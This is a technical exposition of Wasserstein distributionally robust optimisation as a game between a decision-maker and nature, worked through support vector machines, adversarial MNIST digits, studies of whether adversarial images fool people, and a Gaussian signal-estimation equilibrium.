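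ℓ(θ, z) = max{ℓ₁(θ, z), …, ℓ_I(θ, z)},

where every piece is convex in θ and concave in z. The absolute error |θ − z| qualifies, with the pieces θ − z and z − θ. The squared error does not, because it curves upward in z everywhere and no finite set of concave pieces can reproduce that. The transport cost must be convex in z, and finitely many convex inequalities must describe both the allowed decisions and the allowed data points. These conditions are stricter than those of the existence theorem.

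### The decision-maker's program

The duality formula from the first section already turns the min-max problem into a minimisation over θ and the price λ. If sⱼ stands for the c-transform at the sample ẑⱼ, the problem is to minimise

λε + p₁s₁ + … + p_J s_J

subject to

max over z of {ℓᵢ(θ, z) − λc(z, ẑⱼ)} ≤ sⱼ for every piece i and every sample j.

Each constraint still contains a maximisation over infinitely many points z. Because the expression in braces is concave in z, convex duality replaces this maximisation with a minimisation over auxiliary variables that has the same value. The minimum is at most sⱼ if some choice of those variables gives a value of at most sⱼ, so the program can include them among its own variables and drop the inner minimisation. The result is a single convex program.

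### Nature's program

Against a fixed θ, nature never needs more than I destinations for the mass it moves from each sample ẑⱼ. For each piece ℓᵢ, nature can take all the mass from ẑⱼ that lands where ℓᵢ is the largest piece and gather it at its average position. The loss does not fall, because ℓᵢ is concave, and the transport cost does not rise, because c is convex.

Let qᵢⱼ be the mass from sample j that nature assigns to piece i, and let zᵢⱼ be its destination. The expected loss is the sum of the terms qᵢⱼ ℓᵢ(θ, zᵢⱼ), which is not concave in q and z together because it multiplies one unknown by a function of another. A change of variables repairs this. Let

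ξᵢⱼ = qᵢⱼ(zᵢⱼ − ẑⱼ),

which is the mass times its displacement. The term qᵢⱼ ℓᵢ(θ, ẑⱼ + ξᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ) is jointly concave in qᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ, and the corresponding cost is jointly convex. With a squared-distance cost, for example, the cost of the move becomes ‖ξᵢⱼ‖²/qᵢⱼ.

When nature moves first, its problem is

max over q and ξ of min over θ of Σᵢⱼ qᵢⱼ ℓᵢ(θ, ẑⱼ + ξᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ).

The masses assigned from sample j must add up to pⱼ, every destination must be an allowed data point, and the total cost, Σᵢⱼ qᵢⱼ c(ẑⱼ + ξᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ, ẑⱼ), must not exceed ε. The inner minimisation is convex in θ, so duality turns it into a maximisation, which merges with the outer one. This adds a vector αᵢⱼ for every piece and sample, which acts as the slope of the corresponding loss term in θ. If every θ is allowed, the slopes must add up to zero, the usual condition for a minimum. Further variables account for any constraints on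 θ.

A solution gives nature's strategy Q*, the distribution that places mass qᵢⱼ at the point ẑⱼ + ξᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ for every pair with qᵢⱼ > 0. The loss is the largest of the pieces, so at each of these points it is at least the corresponding ℓᵢ. For every θ, L(θ, Q*) is therefore at least the sum in nature's program, so its minimum over θ is at least the program's optimal value. Shafiee and colleagues show that this optimal value equals the min-max value. No distribution can give nature more than that when it moves first, so Q* is least favourable.

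The recipe fails if a solution contains a pair with qᵢⱼ = 0 but ξᵢⱼ ≠ 0. Such a pair describes a vanishing amount of mass that travels infinitely far, as in the previous section's example without an equilibrium. The solution then yields a sequence of distributions whose objective values approach the optimum, instead of a single distribution that attains it. This cannot happen if the data space is compact or the transport cost grows faster than linearly.

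Theorem 2.17 of Shafiee and colleagues collects these results. Under the convexity conditions and some technical ones, the min-max and max-min values agree. Any solution of the decision-maker's program contains a robust decision θ*, and any solution of nature's program in which no mass escapes gives a least favourable distribution Q*. Every such pair (θ*, Q*) is an equilibrium, so the two programs can be solved separately. Nature's program always has a solution. The decision-maker's has one if, for example, the compactness condition on good decisions from the previous section holds.

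### The hinge loss

A support vector machine assigns a label y, either +1 or −1, to a vector of features x. It predicts +1 when θ·x is positive and −1 when it is negative. Its training loss is the hinge loss,

ℓ(θ, (x, y)) = max{0, 1 − y θ·x}.

The loss is zero when the point lies on the correct side with enough margin (y θ·x ≥ 1), and grows linearly as y θ·x falls below 1. It is the larger of two pieces, 0 and 1 − y θ·x. Each piece is linear in θ and in x, so it is both convex and concave.

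The labels are an obstacle because the set {−1, +1} is not convex. Shafiee and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to losses that depend arbitrarily on any part of the data that nature cannot alter. In their support vector machine, the transport cost of moving a point from x̂ to x is the distance ‖x − x̂‖ in some norm, and the cost of changing its label is infinite, so nature cannot change labels.

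With this cost, the decision-maker's program becomes very simple. If nature moves a point by a distance t in the most harmful direction, y θ·x falls by t‖θ‖∗, where the dual norm ‖θ‖∗ is the largest value of θ·v over all vectors v of norm 1. The move costs λt. If λ is below ‖θ‖∗, nature gains without limit by moving farther, and the c-transform is infinite. If λ is at least ‖θ‖∗, moving never pays, and the c-transform equals the hinge loss at the original sample. The best price is therefore λ = ‖θ‖∗, and the program reduces to

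min over θ of ε‖θ‖∗ + (1/J) Σⱼ max{0, 1 − yⱼ θ·xⱼ}.

This is a support vector machine with norm regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss. Practitioners use such penalties to limit overfitting, and the textbook version penalises the squared Euclidean norm. Here the penalty follows from the game. Its coefficient is nature's budget, and its norm is the dual of the norm that measures nature's moves.

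Nature's program simplifies as well, provided that the features can take any values. Let qⱼ be the mass from sample j that nature assigns to the piece 1 − y θ·x. Nature tries to arrange this mass so that the total of y x over it is zero. Every θ then has an expected loss of at least Σⱼ qⱼ, because the terms in θ cancel over the assigned mass and the loss on the remaining mass is never negative. Before any move, the total of y x is Σⱼ qⱼyⱼxⱼ, and cancelling it costs at least the norm of this vector. So nature solves

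max of Σⱼ qⱼ subject to ‖Σⱼ qⱼyⱼxⱼ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ qⱼ ≤ 1/J for every j.

In other words, nature makes as much of the mass as it can afford useless to every linear classifier.

### Two points by hand

Take two samples with one feature each. The first is at x = +1 with label +1, and the second is at x = −1 with label −1. Each has probability ½, and the budget is ε = 0.2. Both samples have yx = 1, so the decision-maker minimises

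0.2|θ| + max{0, 1 − θ}.

The worst-case loss is 1 − 0.8θ for θ between 0 and 1, and 0.2θ for θ above 1. It falls until θ = 1 and then rises, so the robust decision is θ* = 1, with a worst-case loss of 0.2. Without the penalty, every θ from 1 upward would have zero training loss, so the penalty selects the smallest of them.

For nature, Σⱼ qⱼyⱼxⱼ is the sum of the two masses it assigns to the piece 1 − y θ·x. Nature need not move this mass. It maximises the sum under the constraint that the sum is at most 0.2, so the max-min value is also 0.2. The table lists four solutions of nature's program before its simplification.

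| Positive point: mass q, and ξ | Negative point: mass q, and ξ | Nature's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.1 and +0.1 | Move 0.1 from each point to 0 |
| 0.1 and −0.2 | 0.1 and 0 | Move 0.1 from +1 to −1, keeping the label +1 |
| 0.2 and −0.2 | 0 and 0 | Move 0.2 from +1 to 0 |
| 0 and −0.2 | 0.2 and 0 | None: the mass escapes to infinity |

The first strategy leaves 0.4 of the probability at each original point and puts 0.2 at zero, where the hinge loss is 1 for every θ. The expected loss is 0.8 max{0, 1 − θ} + 0.2, which has its minimum of 0.2 at every θ ≥ 1. But only θ = 1 is robust. At θ = 2, for instance, nature could raise the loss to 0.4.

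The second strategy plants a small group of points with the label +1 in the middle of the negative class. The expected loss is 0.9 max{0, 1 − θ} + 0.1 max{0, 1 + θ}, and its only minimiser is θ = 1, again with a loss of 0.2. Any larger weight increases the loss on the planted points.

Suppose nature only looks for a best response to θ = 1. It could move all of the positive point's mass, 0.5, by a distance of 0.4 to x = 0.6. The cost is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the loss is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, as large as under the equilibrium strategies. But the moved point is still on the correct side, so the decision-maker can raise the weight to θ = 1/0.6, about 1.67. Then θx is 1 at the moved point and more than 1 at the other, and the loss drops to zero.

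Nature can best respond to θ = 1 by moving a mass m of the positive point a distance of 0.2/m, which uses the whole budget and produces a loss of 0.2 whatever the value of m. If the decision-maker then increases θ slightly, the loss changes at the rate 0.2 − m. In an equilibrium this rate cannot be negative, so m can be at most 0.2 and the mass must move at least as far as x = 0. Nature therefore has to move a small share of the points far enough that they carry either no information or misleading information about the label. Shifting many points slightly causes the same loss at θ = 1, but the decision-maker can undo it by increasing θ.

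The last row of the table represents a sequence of distributions in which nature moves mass 0.5/n from +1 to 1 − 0.4n, so the mass shrinks as the distance grows. The growing distance is harmless in this example because every member of the sequence from n = 3 onward is already an equilibrium strategy. However, a solver that returns this row has not returned a distribution, so the user would need a different solution or a member of the sequence.

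The critical budget is ε = 1. At or above it, nature can make the mean of y x over the whole distribution zero. The value of the game is then 1, and θ = 0, which ignores the feature, is a robust decision.

### A continuum of equilibria

The freedom in the example is general. Shafiee and colleagues prove, in their Proposition 4.1, that this support vector machine game has a continuum of least favourable distributions, and therefore a continuum of equilibria. Take any solution q of nature's simplified program and let

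r = −Σⱼ qⱼyⱼxⱼ

be the total shift that nature must produce. It can divide r among the samples with qⱼ > 0 in any shares aⱼ that are nonnegative and sum to 1. The assigned mass of sample j then moves by yⱼaⱼr/qⱼ. Moving it costs aⱼ‖r‖, so the total cost is ‖r‖ whatever the shares. In the two-point example with masses of 0.1 each, equal shares give the first strategy in the table, and giving the whole shift to the positive point gives the second.

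This game still has an equilibrium even though the growth condition fails, because nature can start from samples where the hinge loss is already rising. From there, each unit of cost adds the same loss however far nature moves the sample, as in the squared-error example.

Convex duality identifies these samples. Those with yⱼ θ*·xⱼ > 1 have qⱼ = 0, so nature leaves them alone. Those with yⱼ θ*·xⱼ < 1 have qⱼ = 1/J, and only samples exactly on the margin (yⱼ θ*·xⱼ = 1) can have qⱼ strictly between 0 and 1/J. The samples with qⱼ > 0, which nature uses against the decision-maker, are the support vectors, the training points that determine the classifier and give the method its name.

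Shafiee and colleagues illustrate this with 20 random samples that have two features each. Ten have the label +1 and come from a normal distribution with mean (1, −1), and ten have the label −1 and come from one with mean (−1, 1). Each feature has a variance of ½, and the budget is ε = 0.1. They solve the game three times, measuring nature's moves with the 1-norm (the sum of the absolute changes in the features), the 2-norm (ordinary distance) and the maximum norm (the largest absolute change in any feature). For each norm they plot the training data and two least favourable distributions, one in which a single sample receives the entire shift and one in which all samples with qⱼ > 0 share it equally. The two distributions look quite different, but the lowest expected loss a linear classifier can achieve is the same on both.

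The norm determines the direction in which nature moves the points. At an equilibrium with θ* ≠ 0, the vector r must minimize θ*·r among vectors of its length. Under the 2-norm, nature therefore moves points perpendicular to the line that separates the classes. Under the 1-norm, it changes only the features with the largest absolute weight. Under the maximum norm, it changes every feature with a nonzero weight by the same amount. In each case, the positive and negative points move in opposite directions, toward each other and possibly past each other.

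### Solving the programs with more data

Shafiee and colleagues solved these programs with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package, rather than gradient descent. Under the 1-norm and the maximum norm, both players' problems are linear programs. Under the 2-norm, they are second-order cone programs, which also allow constraints on Euclidean lengths. In either case, a solver can certify its answer, because if feasible solutions for the two players have the same value, both are optimal.

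For 20 samples the computation is trivial, but the general programs grow quickly. With 1,000 samples, 100 features, 100 weights and two loss pieces, nature's program has 2,000 masses, 200,000 coordinates for the vectors ξᵢⱼ and another 200,000 for the slopes αᵢⱼ. The simplified hinge-loss version has just 1,000 variables, one per sample, but is valid only when the features are unbounded. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) considered the usual large linear programs for worst-case distributions practical only for small datasets in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*.

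The decision-maker's side is easier because its objective is an average over samples, so gradient-type methods can process a few samples at a time. The hinge loss and the norm have corners, where the gradient does not exist. At a corner, a subgradient method uses the slope of any line that touches the graph from below. In the two-point example, the slope jumps from −0.8 to 0.2 at θ = 1, so the step size has to shrink to keep the method from moving back and forth across the minimum.

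*Fast Epigraphical Projection-based Incremental Algorithms for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Support Vector Machine* (Li, Chen and So, 2020) gives two methods of this kind for the 1-, 2- and maximum norms. Both optimise θ and λ jointly under the constraint ‖θ‖∗ ≤ λ. One method takes a subgradient step on a small batch of samples and projects the result back onto the constraint set. The other takes one sample at a time and exactly minimises its loss plus a penalty for moving far from the current point. The paper's version of the game also lets nature flip a label at a penalty κ, and setting κ to infinity gives the program above.

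When nature's moves are measured with the 1-norm or the maximum norm, Li and colleagues prove that the distance to the solutions shrinks by a constant factor with each pass through the data, provided the step sizes shrink geometrically. For the 2-norm, they prove this only under an additional regularity assumption, and without it the guaranteed rate falls to 1/√k after k passes. In their experiments, their algorithms were orders of magnitude faster than existing ones, and the advantage grew with the size of the problem. The algorithms compute the robust decision but not nature's strategy.

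Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, compute both sides' strategies. For a fixed θ, only the budget links the samples in nature's problem. Their algorithm gives each sample its own budget and computes the largest loss that the sample's mass can produce within that budget. It coordinates the samples through a common penalty λ on budget use, which it raises if they use too much in total and lowers if they use too little. The running time grows linearly with the number of samples and quadratically with the number of loss pieces.

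To reach an equilibrium, the algorithm repeatedly computes nature's best response to the current θ, then takes a subgradient step for the decision-maker against that distribution. These alternating moves can cycle, as in the squared-error example, so Chen and colleagues return the average of each player's choices over all rounds. In that example, the average of nature's two distributions is its equilibrium strategy.

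Their guarantee rests on regret, which is the decision-maker's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single decision in hindsight. Let θ̄ and Q̄ be the averages of the decision-maker's and nature's strategies over those rounds. Because the loss is convex in θ, the worst-case loss at θ̄ is at most the average of each round's worst-case loss. If nature's best responses are exact, this average is the decision-maker's average incurred loss, which exceeds the lowest possible loss against Q̄ by the regret divided by T. With subgradient steps the regret grows only like √T, so the gap between the worst-case loss at θ̄ and the lowest possible loss against Q̄ shrinks like 1/√T, and reaching a gap of ζ takes on the order of 1/ζ² rounds. In their experiments, this approach significantly outperformed state-of-the-art solvers applied to the full convex programs.

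The average distribution can become unwieldy because each round can add a new set of points. Chen and colleagues also show how to compress it. Against a fixed θ, nature needs at most J + 1 points. A least favourable distribution needs at most J + n + 1, where n is the number of weights in θ, and never more than IJ. With J = 1,000 samples, n = 100 weights and I = 2 pieces, the limit falls from 2,000 points to 1,101. The two-point example shows why a least favourable distribution can need more points than a best response. The best response that moves the positive class to 0.6 uses two points. With only two points, nature would have to move each class as a whole, and it cannot move either class as far as zero, so a large enough θ would always reduce the loss to zero. An equilibrium strategy therefore has to split at least one class.

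The main results of Chen and colleagues assume that the loss grows more slowly than the transport cost or that the data space is bounded. They treat the hinge loss with a norm cost on an unbounded space separately, because nature may have no best response away from the equilibrium. In the two-point example at θ = 1.2, both samples have margins above 1, so the first part of any move produces no loss. Moving a mass m of the positive point by 0.2/m gives an expected loss of 0.24 − 0.2m, as long as the moved point's loss is positive. As nature moves less mass farther, the expected loss approaches the worst-case value of 0.24 but never reaches it.

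## Handwritten digits: why nature's equilibrium images can deceive people

Shafiee and colleagues also applied their support vector machine to pictures, so that readers can see nature's data points. The task is to tell handwritten 3s from 8s in MNIST, a collection of scanned digits that has long been a standard test for image classifiers. Each picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The label is +1 for a 3 and −1 for an 8. As before, the loss is the hinge loss and nature cannot change labels. The transport cost per unit of probability moved from one image to another is the largest change in any single pixel.

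The reference distribution puts probability 0.1 on each of the first ten images in the dataset. For several budgets, Shafiee and colleagues solved the two convex programs to find a robust classifier θ* and a least favourable distribution. They then computed nature's best response to θ*.

In nature's best response, the altered images differ from the originals in only a few pixels, and the changes look like noise. Some images in the least favourable distribution differ much more visibly. For example, the sixth training image shows an 8, and at every positive budget nature moves some of its probability to an image that looks like a 3. This new image does not appear in the training data, and it keeps the label 8. Shafiee and colleagues conclude that the best response can at most deceive an algorithm, while the Nash strategy can deceive a person.

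### Why it pays to make the classes overlap

Shafiee and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the best response only has to fool one classifier, while the Nash strategy is meant to fool every possible one. The balance condition from the previous section makes this more precise. A Nash strategy makes y x sum to zero over the mass that nature uses against the decision-maker, so the 3s and 8s in that mass have the same total brightness in every pixel. A best response to θ* need not meet this condition. If the totals differ in some pixel, the decision-maker could gain by changing that pixel's weight, but the best-response problem keeps the weights fixed.

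An example with two pixels shows the difference. Brightness runs from −1 to 1, so 0 is mid-grey. Half the data are at (1, 1) with the label +1, half are at (−1, −1) with the label −1, and the budget is 0.1. Either pixel alone separates the classes. The classifier θ* = (1, 0), which uses only the first pixel, is robust, with a worst-case loss of 0.1. One of nature's best responses moves 0.1 of the probability from (1, 1) to (0, 1), where the loss is 1. But the second pixel still separates the classes, so the decision-maker can switch to θ = (0, 1) and suffer no loss.

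Nature could have moved the same probability to (0, 0), because under the maximum norm changing both pixels by 1 is no larger a change than changing one by 1. The hinge loss at this mid-grey point is 1 for every θ, so every classifier would have an expected loss of at least 0.1. Nature could also move 0.05 of the probability from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) and keep the label −1. The moved points are then identical to points of the other class, and the lowest expected loss any classifier can reach is again 0.1. This strategy corresponds to the 8 that became a 3.

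The digit classifier probably resembles (1, 0). Robustness against maximum-norm changes penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to set most weights to exactly zero. Without the limits on brightness, the decision-maker's linear program always has a solution with at most ten nonzero weights, one for each training image. The limits complicate the program, but it still penalises weights on individual pixels. Nature gains nothing by changing pixels with zero weight, which would explain why its best response altered only a few pixels. Its Nash strategy has to account for the zero-weight pixels too, because the decision-maker could start using them.

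The maximum norm also helps explain why the false 3 appears at every budget. No pixel can change by more than 1, so turning any image into any other uses at most 1 unit of budget per unit of probability. A budget of 0.01 therefore lets nature completely redraw 1% of the total probability, which is a tenth of the probability of one training image. With a smaller budget, the false 3 carries less probability but can look just as convincing.

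### What ten images can establish

The contrast between noise and deception is weaker than it looks in the pictures, because neither the best response nor the least favourable distribution needs to be unique. Every least favourable distribution is also a best response to θ*, so the false 3 belongs to a best response too. When there are many best responses, the solver returns an arbitrary one, which here happened to look like noise. The choice among least favourable distributions can be just as arbitrary. In the two-pixel example, nature does equally well with the grey image and with the copy of the other class, although only the copy would mislead anyone about its class. The equilibrium condition requires the brightness totals to balance, which can happen without any single image resembling the other digit.

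Shafiee and colleagues judged the images by eye and did not test them on other people. They describe the sixth training image as "arguably" an 8, so it may have been easy to convert, and they call only some of the least favourable images deceptive. With only ten training images, a classifier with 784 weights can also rely on accidental differences in a handful of pixels, and an attack on those differences will look like noise. With thousands of training images, θ* would have to rely on differences that hold for most 3s and 8s, and the best responses to it might look more like digits.

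A related game shows that an equilibrium strategy does not have to be deceptive. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, let an attacker alter every image while a classifier from a known class learns to recover the labels. In the MNIST experiment nature's budget is an average over all the data, but here no pixel of any image may change by more than ε. For linear classifiers with the logistic loss, a smooth relative of the hinge loss, they derive the equilibrium exactly. If the optimal classifier w* has no zero weights, the attacker replaces each image x with

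x − yε sign(w*).

All images of a class therefore receive the same pattern of lighter and darker pixels. This is a Nash strategy and also the only best response to w*, but with a small ε an 8 would still look like an 8. Nature could redraw a digit in the MNIST experiment because the constraint there limits the average change across images, which allows large changes to a few of them.

The case for overlap is stronger when the decision-maker can choose from a richer class of classifiers. Bose and colleagues show that the attacker's optimal distribution is the one whose best classifier in the class has the highest loss. Suppose the class contains every possible function and the loss is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities. The best classifier then predicts the true probability of each label given the image, and its remaining loss measures how uncertain the label is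 given the image. This uncertainty is zero unless images with different labels coincide. The attacker can therefore gain against unrestricted classifiers only by making such images coincide. If it can move each image by at most ε, it can do this only where two originals with different labels lie within 2ε of each other.

Bose and colleagues use a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents to illustrate how the best attack depends on the class of classifiers. The best attack on linear classifiers shifted each crescent as a block, while the best attack on polynomial classifiers pushed the corners of the crescents closer together.

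### Attacks that work on more than one model

An adversarial example made for one model often fools others too. This property, called transferability, matters for security because an attacker can do damage without access to the target model. A best response is not guaranteed to transfer, as the switch from (1, 0) to (0, 1) showed. Under a least favourable distribution, however, every θ in Θ has an expected loss of at least the value of the game. Shafiee and colleagues therefore recommend the max-min problem as a systematic source of transferable examples. This lower bound holds only for models in Θ and applies to the average loss over the whole distribution, so a particular image can still fail to fool a particular model.

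Bose and colleagues tested the idea with neural networks, to which their equilibrium theorem does not strictly apply. They trained an attack-generating network alongside a classifier that kept adapting to its attacks, then tried the attacks on classifiers not used in the training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attacks could change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range. With a VGG-16 network as the training classifier, they produced error rates between 85% and 98% on five types of network, against 59% to 65% for the best competing method. The advantage was smaller with a ResNet-18 as the training classifier (80% to 97%, against 74% to 90%). In a test on MNIST where the attacker knew the type of network but not its training data, the method tied with the best competitor at 89.5%.

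These results support one part of the explanation, that attacks become more general when they have to work against a classifier that adapts. The attacks transferred much less well to a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, raising its error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%. Bose and colleagues did not study whether the images fooled people.

### Best responses to robust networks

Other evidence suggests that an attack on a single fixed model can also look meaningful, provided the model is robust. Adversarial training repeatedly attacks a network's training images and fits the network to the results. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports that the features learned this way tend to align better with human perception than those of ordinary networks. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*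 (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that attacks on adversarially trained networks can gradually change a CIFAR-10 image from one class into another.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how often this misleads people. They trained a CIFAR-10 network that still classified 73.71% of 10,000 test images correctly under a standard set of attacks that could change each colour value by at most 8/255. This accuracy was a record at the time. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that the network got wrong. The labellers' accuracy was on average 25 percentage points lower on these images than on the originals.

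Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these (about 280), the network and most of the labellers made the same wrong choice. The rest showed no clear object. The labellers were few and belonged to the team, and the photographs are so small that even the originals can be hard to recognise, but the design does compare each altered image with its original.

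All of these attacks were best responses to one known network, with a strict limit on the change to each pixel, so an attacker can deceive people without playing a Nash strategy. Adversarial training had already removed many of the network's weaknesses to noise, so a successful attack was more likely to change something people also look at. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues that supports this. It found that attacks on a network tricked people more easily after adversarial training than before it. The digit classifier θ* was also robust, but the best response to it still looked like noise. A linear classifier fitted to ten images can be robust compared with other linear classifiers without sharing many features with human vision.

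### What experiments on people add

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested the link between transfer and human perception more directly. They selected examples that transferred strongly across computer vision models and adapted the models to match the early stages of human vision. The examples influenced how people classified images when they saw them only briefly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also report an influence on people's choices. Both effects are much weaker than the one Shafiee and colleagues describe, in which a viewer sees a 3.

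Psychologists have disagreed about how similarly people and networks label adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reports that people can anticipate the labels machines give to many kinds of adversarial image, including handwritten digits. A reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), found the agreement weak and highly variable. Much of it seemed to come from the limited choice of answers and from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features. With better controls, agreement fell to near chance. Even when several networks confidently gave an image the same label, people seldom agreed with them. This counts against a simple version of the explanation, in which any image that fools enough models will also fool a person.

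In a larger experiment, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested four adversarially trained classifiers on photograph-like images. They searched for images on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might label an image a lion and the other a garbage truck. They searched over the inputs of an image generator, which kept the results from turning into plain noise. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgments for each of 1,008 images.

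On the images that targeted it, each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority view of the other participants predicted the same choices with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. The average over the four networks had to be about 50%, because the two networks always disagree and each choice therefore matches exactly one of them. But none of the four did clearly better than the others, which the design did not guarantee. If one of them had shared people's category boundaries, it would have scored about 86%, as Reznik and colleagues confirmed in a simulation.

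Seventeen other robust networks, not used to make the images, matched an individual participant 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. More robust networks did not agree better with people. Adversarial training constrains a network only near natural images, and many of the test images lay farther away. Nature's false 3, whose pixels could change by any amount, also lay farther away.

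The gap between 50% and 67% fits Shafiee and colleagues' explanation quite well. An image made to fool one network exploits that network's peculiarities, and other networks are more likely to classify it as people do. An attack that has to fool all of the networks has fewer peculiarities to exploit. Fooling a whole class of models therefore makes an image more likely to deceive people, but doesn't guarantee it, because the networks also share errors that people do not make.

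Two smaller observations also differ on whether attacks that fool networks change what people see. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people were over 93% accurate when labelling photographs under geometric masks that had fooled some networks very effectively. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks that change each colour value by at most 8/255, against an ensemble that combines several image resolutions. The successful attacks "not infrequently" changed what people saw too, though this was an informal impression without a count.

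### An adversarial example or a wrong label?

The image that looks like a 3 still has the label 8, so a classifier that outputs 3 incurs a loss, even though most people would also say 3. Whether this is a fair test depends on what the label records. If it records the digit the writer meant, the image is a badly written 8. Such images exist, and no classifier can avoid some loss on them. If the label records what a reader sees, nature has produced a mislabelled 3.

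The rules of the game do not distinguish between the two cases. Nature cannot change a label, but it can redraw an 8 as a 3 and keep the label 8, which gives the classifier a mislabeled 3. The ban on changing labels therefore does not protect the decision-maker from label errors. It only means that nature must move the image to create one, and how far depends on the distance between the classes. Under ordinary Euclidean distance, redrawing an 8 would count as a larger change, because every changed pixel adds to the distance.

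Tramèr and colleagues asked forty people to label altered images of digits. To make most of these, they began with an image such as an 8, found the closest training image of another digit after small shifts and rotations, and copied over as little of the difference as they could. In one example, this turns an 8 into a 3. The method involves no classifier, so one can make deceptive digits without solving a game. They also altered some digits by hand. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on the same new digit.

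| Alteration | Share of images with a new label |
|---|---|
| Automatic, about 25 pixels changed | 55% |
| Automatic, each pixel changed by at most 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, each pixel changed by at most 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatic, each pixel changed by at most 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, each pixel changed by at most 0.4 | 88% |

People labelled unaltered digits almost unanimously, so carelessness does not explain why their labels changed. At the time, researchers commonly tested robustness on MNIST with limits of 0.3 and 0.4, assuming that changes of this size leave the digit intact.

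One network was proven to have at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof was correct, but it used the original labels for the altered images. On the hand-altered digits, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues call such images invariance adversarial examples, because the model's answer stays the same when the meaning of the image changes. In their experiments, robust networks made this error more often than an ordinary network.

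The same danger exists in the digit game. A decision-maker who treats the false 3 as a genuine 8 has a reason to make the classifier less certain about real 3s. This is the right hedge at the equilibrium if some writers' 8s look like the false 3. But if the label is wrong, part of the worst-case loss measures disagreement with a bad label, and the hedge is unnecessary.

A modeller could forbid the moves that change what people see by giving them an infinite cost, but it is hard to know which moves those are. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one could classify any new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled image.

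Bartoldson and colleagues instead check the images after the attack and discard the invalid ones. This raised their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, and their estimate of human accuracy on the same test from 90.46% to 96.46%. Their method needs people to look at the images, and its result depends on how many of them must agree that an image no longer matches its label.

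## Estimating a noisy signal: a Gaussian equilibrium

The support vector machine games reduced to finite programs because their reference distributions sat on finitely many points. For one family of continuous distributions, both players' strategies are computable too. Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Bayesian and Minimax Mean Square Error Estimation*, study a decision-maker who has to guess an unknown signal x from a noisy observation

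y = Hx + w,

where H is a known matrix and w is random noise. The decision is an estimator, a function ψ that turns each observation y into a guess ψ(y). The loss is the squared distance between the signal and the guess, ‖x − ψ(y)‖².

The reference distributions of the signal and the noise are both Gaussian. Nature may replace the signal distribution with any distribution within 2-Wasserstein distance ρₓ of it, and the noise distribution with any within 2-Wasserstein distance ρ_w, but must keep the signal and the noise independent.

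The general existence theorem does not cover this game, because the squared error grows as fast as the transport cost and the independence requirement makes the ambiguity set nonconvex. For example, suppose nature tosses a coin and makes both the signal and the noise more variable if it lands heads. A large signal then makes large noise more likely, so the mixture violates independence even though both of its components satisfy it. Nguyen and colleagues prove that an equilibrium still exists, in which nature's strategy is Gaussian and the decision-maker's is an affine estimator, ψ(y) = Ay + b.

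### One signal and one noise term

Let x and w be single numbers and let H = 1. Under the reference distributions both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An estimator of the form ψ(y) = ay multiplies the observation by a number a, its gain. The error is then (1 − a)x − aw. If the signal has standard deviation s, the noise has standard deviation t and both means are 0, the expected squared error is

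(1 − a)²s² + a²t².

The best gain is a = s²/(s² + t²), which leaves an error of s²t²/(s² + t²). Under the reference distributions, the gain and the error are both 0.5.

The Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians with the same mean is the difference between their standard deviations, so when both radii are 0.1, nature can choose s and t anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The remaining error increases with both s and t, so nature sets both to 1.1, and the error rises to 1.21/2 = 0.605. The gain stays at 0.5 because signal and noise have grown in the same proportion.

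Non-Gaussian distributions do not help nature. With a gain of 0.5 and zero means, the error is a quarter of the sum of the two mean squares. By the triangle inequality, no distribution within 0.1 of the reference has a root mean square above 1.1, so the error cannot exceed 0.605. Nature could use part of its budget to shift the means, but that would leave less for increasing the variances, and in this example the trade never raises the error.

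The robust estimator does change when nature can alter the signal and the noise by different amounts. Suppose nature can inflate the signal's standard deviation by 0.5 but cannot change the noise. It chooses s = 1.5, and the best gain rises from 0.5 to 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. The decision-maker now trusts the observation more because more of its variation comes from the signal. If nature could inflate only the noise by 0.5, the gain would fall to about 0.31.

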